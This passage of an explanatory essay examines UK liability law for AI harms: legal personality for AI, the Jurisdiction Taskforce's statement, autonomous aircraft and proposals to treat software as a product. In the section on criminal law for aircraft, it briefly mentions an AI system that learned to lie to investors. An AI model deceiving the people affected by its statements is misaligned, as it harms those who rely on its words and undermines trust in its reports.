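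The scheme therefore fits narrow products much better than general-purpose models. A regulator could plausibly approve a diagnostic tool or a cleaning robot, and Parliament could require insurance for either. But *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that existing policies on industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are not enough for AI systems that act in the physical world, whose risks include mass surveillance and malicious use.

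### Making the AI itself liable

The one reform the Law Commission explored was legal personality, which would let people sue an AI system directly. A legal person need not be human, and it can own property, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, and the Law Commission noted that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have also had a form of legal personality. Legal Futures reported the idea under the headline *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, although the Law Commission did not recommend it.

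The Law Commission listed three arguments for giving AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps, it could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and it might give AI systems a reason to behave safely, if they could respond to the threat of being sued. The Law Commission also warned that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and that it would be complicated to let a system hold the money needed to pay claims.

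The argument that legal personality for AI would encourage innovation and the argument that it would shield developers from liability describe the same effect. Developers would have more freedom to experiment because victims of accidents could no longer claim compensation from them. Unless the AI system had enough money of its own, victims could sue it but could not recover what they were owed.

The Law Commission also asked which AI systems should qualify for legal personality, whether they should have owners with limited liability, as companies do, and what standard of care they should meet. It doubted that any existing system was advanced enough. It cited an open letter, which had 285 signatories at the time, describing legal personality for robots as ethically and legally inappropriate. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argued that existing frameworks can handle accountability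 gaps in the short term, though superintelligence might eventually require a rethink.

Making an ASDE answerable is simpler than giving an AI system legal personality, because the ASDE is an existing company that must show it has enough money. An AI system would have only the money that someone gave it, and its developer would have an incentive to give it little. Parliament could set a minimum, but it could just as easily require the developer to hold that money. For now, an ASDE and compulsory insurance seem able to do better almost everything that legal personality would do.

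### The view that existing law can cope

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group set up with the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, as its chair, is more optimistic about the current law. Its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers civil liability for harm that nobody set out to cause. According to Freshfields' summary, its central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with such harm without a new liability regime for AI.

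The drafters included Lucy McCormick, the barrister who had written about the 2022 vehicles report. They consulted an expert group that included Green and Workman, though neither necessarily agreed with every conclusion. The lead drafter, Matthew Lavy, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law ought to be. Lavy argued that in practice the harm usually results from someone's decision to use the AI, or sometimes from a decision not to use it.

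According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thought that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. That would give the patient in the Law Commission's example a better chance of compensation than the Law Commission suggested. The trust would pay the patient and could then seek a contribution from the developer, much like the insurer scheme for vehicles.

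The taskforce also thought that the developer of a narrow medical tool might owe patients a duty if it should have known the tool's errors were likely and hard for radiologists to spot. A foundation model developer would probably not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

The investors might also have a civil claim. A court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. But the taskforce did not consider criminal law, so its statement does not settle whether the company committed an offence.

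The taskforce thought that a developer who issues safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care in negligence. A&O Shearman noted that this could discourage updates, but thought the fear of being sued for not updating would probably outweigh that effect. The vehicle scheme avoids the problem because an ASDE must keep its cars safe whether or not it has issued updates before.

Consultees on the draft statement asked about remaining gaps, including causation, which may be impossible to prove if nobody can explain what the AI did. Lavy told the Law Gazette that this gap was more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways around similar problems. In claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, they have held employers liable for materially increasing the risk when the science could not show whose asbestos caused the disease. But they have not yet extended that approach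 beyond personal injury. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026) welcomed the draft but wanted it to explore personal injury claims further.

Another gap is harm from AI that someone used without negligence, as with the domestic robot. The courts' flexible approach to causation does not help, because there is no breach of duty to connect to the injury. The taskforce and the Law Commission largely agree about this part of the law. Whether victims should bear such losses is a political choice, and Parliament decided in 2018 that victims of self-driving cars should not have to.

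Strict liability could protect victims in some of these cases, but it currently covers AI only in physical products. A family could bring a product liability claim over a faulty robot, but probably not over the same software on their own computer. Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, acknowledged in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this gap may need legislation. On the day it published *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission announced that it would review the restriction to physical products.

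## The Commission's later choices for aircraft and defective products

The Law Commission has since worked on two projects where it could have reused parts of the vehicle scheme. It finished a review of uncrewed aircraft in May 2026 and opened a consultation on defective products that October. For aircraft with no pilot, it favoured making one company answerable, but chose the company that runs the flight. It left responsibility with any human who can intervene, and it kept aviation's existing compensation rules. Its product liability proposals would give victims more companies to sue.

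### A pilot who can intervene stays responsible

The Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority asked for the aircraft review. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a summary of the final report, covers drones, small passenger aircraft that take off vertically, and the traffic services they need.

Under existing law, an uncrewed flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. The Law Commission recommended keeping this definition. Someone who watches an aircraft fly itself and could change its course is therefore a remote pilot. On commercial flights, that person should have the same responsibilities as the commander of a crewed aircraft.

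A user-in-charge is in almost the opposite position, able to take the wheel but not responsible for the driving. The legal line for cars depends on whether the vehicle needs a human to monitor it, while for aircraft it depends on whether a human could step in. An aircraft that flew well by itself would therefore still have a responsible pilot if somebody on the ground could override it.

The Law Commission thought this line made it clear who was accountable for every part of a flight, and most consultees agreed. Some in the industry had suggested a new role, "flight supervisor", for a person overseeing several aircraft. The Law Commission replied that it would be hard at present to tell a supervisor from a remote pilot, and that the existing term fits the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation.

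This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 evidence that people are bad at monitoring machines. One remote pilot could be in charge of several aircraft at once if the regulator permits it, though the Law Commission said this would need extra safeguards. A person watching six aircraft that almost never go wrong is likely to lose concentration, but would still have a commander's responsibilities for all six. The rule is easier to defend for pilots than for motorists because pilots are trained professionals and a regulator can limit their workload.

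The Law Commission was also more cautious about handovers than it had been for vehicles. The vehicle scheme sets when responsibility passes to the user-in-charge after a transition demand. For aircraft, the Law Commission found too little information to recommend general rules on switching between autonomous and remotely piloted flight. It said only that if the government allows switching, the rules must specify who is responsible before, during and after it.

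### One operator for a flight with no pilot

If no remote pilot can intervene, someone else has to take on the pilot's duties. For future passenger flights, the Law Commission considered giving those duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not intervene in the air but would be responsible for matters such as safety briefings. It preferred the operator, so that one actor would be legally responsible for safety. It did not make this a formal recommendation, because nobody yet knows exactly what the duties will be.

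The Law Commissions wanted an ASDE for much the same reason, but an aircraft operator is closer to a NUIC operator. An ASDE is responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, while an aircraft operator may have bought its aircraft from another firm and know little about the software. The Law Commission left aircraft design to the existing airworthiness certification system, which it considered adequate for simpler AI. It does not expect approvals of the most advanced AI for at least a decade.

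The Law Commission was firmer about drone flights that need specific authorisation. The current rules require the operator to allocate tasks such as avoiding collisions, which makes little sense when nobody can intervene. It recommended that the operator should have to use a drone that can perform these tasks itself. In effect, this changes the operator's duty from flying carefully to choosing a suitable drone, and the operator will have to rely heavily on the manufacturer's information.

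The Law Commission also wanted flight data recorders to be compulsory on autonomous drones and vertical take-off aircraft, to help accident investigators. It asked the government to consider insurers' access to data as part of a wider review of insurance for uncrewed aircraft. Access to data from cars is also a problem for motor insurers.

One of the criminal law recommendations could be useful beyond aviation. Endangering an aircraft by communicating false information is already an offence. The Law Commission wants the offence to cover a person who deliberately deploys an autonomous system for this purpose, even if the system composes the message. A similar rule would cover a company that set up an AI system to deceive investors, but not the company in the 2025 AI paper, whose system learned to lie without anyone intending it.

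### Compensation that aviation law already provides

Aviation law had already dealt with most of the problem that led Parliament to make motor insurers pay victims directly. Under the Montreal Convention 1999, airlines and other carriers are strictly liable when passengers die or are injured. Under British law, an aircraft's owner, or a company leasing it long term, is strictly liable for damage on the ground. If a delivery drone drops a parcel through a roof, for example, the householder does not have to prove carelessness.

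The Law Commission concluded that these rules would still work for uncrewed aircraft. Consultees worried that the minimum cover for passengers might be too low, but they wanted countries to update the Montreal Convention instead of writing special rules for uncrewed flight.

After a car crash, the insurer pays the victim and the ASDE answers to the regulator, whereas in aviation the operator could end up doing both. This would be simpler for everyone else, but the operator would have to pay for faults it did not cause and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Law Commission thought litigation might focus more on manufacturers and designers as automation increases. As in 2022, it left their liability to a general review of product liability, so who finally pays for car and aircraft accidents may depend on that review.

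### Software as a product

The Law Commission opened its consultation on 8 October 2026. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) acknowledged that the Commission's earlier reports had noted the need for this work.

The provisional definition on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page would extend the Consumer Protection Act 1987 beyond physical products to software and AI systems, however the customer receives them, and to the design features of social media and other online platforms. A clear definition would avoid some pointless disputes. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

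The Law Commission would also allow claims against online marketplaces, companies that store and dispatch goods for sellers, and the UK authorised representatives of overseas firms. It would create a new framework for psychiatric harm and let claimants recover for destroyed or corrupted data.

AI products often change after sale, so the Law Commission proposes to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product. At present, strict liability generally ends ten years after the producer supplied the product. The Law Commission would restart this period when a producer makes a substantial modification, and extend it to 25 years for latent harm. It will be hard to decide which modifications are substantial. Retraining a general-purpose model to read X-rays surely would be, but a monthly update that slightly changes how a robot recognises obstacles might not be, even if it causes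 an accident.

A claim would still succeed only if the product was defective. The Law Commission found it unclear what courts should consider when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, and it proposes a clearer, more structured test.

AI makes the test harder to apply. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues, in an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, that AI-driven products show "behavior" where traditional products have fixed conditions, and that the law sets standards of behaviour for people but not for products. A cracked element in a kettle is a fixed condition, but a robot might behave well ten thousand times and badly once with the same parts and code. Vehicle law has a standard of behaviour, the careful and competent driver, but most AI products have no equivalent.

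The Law Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. A court would treat the product as defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission also proposes a mechanism for sharing the risk in these cases. If this mechanism allowed partial damages, for instance, a claimant who could not fully prove the case might recover half the loss instead of nothing.

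### What a motor insurer could recover

Suppose an insurer has paid £300,000 to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The car's maker had bought the driving software from another firm. Two years after the sale, that firm sent out an update that stopped the car from recognising people carrying umbrellas.

Under current law, the insurer can bring a strict liability claim against the car maker, because a car with dangerous software is a defective physical product. But the maker has a defence if it proves the defect did not exist when it supplied the car. The software firm sent only a download, which is probably not a product, so the insurer would have to prove the firm was negligent.

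Under the proposals, the update would be a product and the software firm could be strictly liable for it. The insurer would benefit without any amendment to the 2018 Act, because section 5 already lets it recover from anyone who is liable to the pedestrian. When the Law Commissions asked whether product liability law on vehicle software needed review, the solicitor Bevan (2019) inferred in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles* that the question was mainly about insurers' claims, not victims'.

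The presumption of defect might help insurers less. An insurer could argue that it has taken over the pedestrian's claim, so a court should ask how hard the case would be for a pedestrian to prove. The software firm would reply that a large insurer with its own engineers has no exceptional difficulty proving the case.

The insurer would probably also have to prove that the defect caused the crash. Freshfields noted that the European Union's revised directive allows presumptions about defect, causation or both, but the Law Commission's list of key proposals includes only a presumption of defect. Causation would be easy to prove if the pedestrian was carrying an umbrella, but much harder if the car failed to brake for no obvious reason.

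The Law Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for the producer to discover the defect. Software firms will surely try this defence when a neural network fails in a new way. Insurers can answer that these systems are known to miss pedestrians sometimes, even if nobody had predicted that umbrellas would cause the failure. Insurers would recover more than they do now, but they would still pay for some unexplained crashes.

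### The domestic robot under the proposals

The family of the infant injured by a cleaning robot can already sue the robot's manufacturer without proving fault. The proposals would help them most if they could not realistically sue the manufacturer. For example, if they bought the robot through an online marketplace from an overseas manufacturer that has since closed, and another firm wrote the software, under the proposals they could claim against the software firm and possibly the marketplace.

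If nobody can explain why the robot hurt the child, the presumption could require the defendants to prove that it was not defective. They would point to the enormous number of tests in which it hurt nobody. These would help to show reasonable care in a negligence case, and although care is not the issue in a product liability case, they would still be evidence of how safe the robot is. The result could depend on whether the new legal test of defect requires courts to look at the robot's overall record or at what it did to this child.

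A robot equivalent of the motor insurer scheme would avoid that argument, because the family would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. The proposals would therefore narrow, but not close, the liability gap that the 2025 AI paper describes.

### Developers who pass on liability

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wanted to go further. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, found that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

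It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*.

The committee's criticism raises a problem for the aviation proposals, because an aircraft operator is a deployer. A large airline can negotiate with a manufacturer over who pays for a software fault, but a small drone company probably has to accept the manufacturer's terms.

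Wider product liability would solve part of this problem. Victims could sue a developer directly, and the 1987 Act already prevents producers from using contract terms to escape liability to victims. But a developer could still require its business customers to reimburse it, so a hospital might pay for a defect in a diagnostic tool that it had no part in designing.

Product liability would also not cover many of the harms that concerned the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about facial recognition in public places. Both can violate people's rights without injuring anyone or damaging property.

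The government had two months to respond to the committee. In the October 2026 Budget, it promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) called this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, although it took up one bullet point in a 166-page document. The pledge could extend liability for insecure software, but it does not meet the committee's call for an AI Bill.

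Businesses have reason to resist wider strict liability, which would raise their costs and could discourage them from launching new products. The law firm Freshfields saw it as a positive sign that the review's terms of reference included considering how to promote innovation and the adoption of emerging technologies. The cost objection is strongest for small software suppliers, which may be unable to predict how customers will use their code or insure against every use. It is weaker for companies that also sell in the European Union, since the revised directive already treats software as a product.

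### Naming a company first or suing afterwards

The main argument for naming a responsible company in advance is that a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. It can refuse to approve a car, check that the ASDE has enough money, and order a repair after a near miss. Product liability may encourage companies to be careful, but a court can award compensation only after someone has suffered damage and sued.

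The Law Commission noted that there are few reported cases under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and that claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation. The think tank IPPR argues in *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* that British civil procedure thwarts attempts to enforce rights against technology companies. Adding defendants gives a claimant a better chance of finding one that can pay, but the claimant could also face more opposing lawyers and experts.

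An argument for relying on lawsuits after harm occurs is that nobody has to predict which products will be dangerous. The Law Commissions took more than three years to design the vehicle scheme, and it became law more than two years after their final report. The government still cannot authorise a car under it. A wider definition of "product" in product liability law could cover cleaning robots, diagnostic tools and tutoring apps as soon as it came into force. Product liability can also reach the supplier whose software caused the harm, even if the product carries another company's brand.

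Vehicle law uses both approaches, since product liability helps determine who bears the cost after the insurer has paid. The family of the child injured by the cleaning robot would have to bring the product liability claim themselves.
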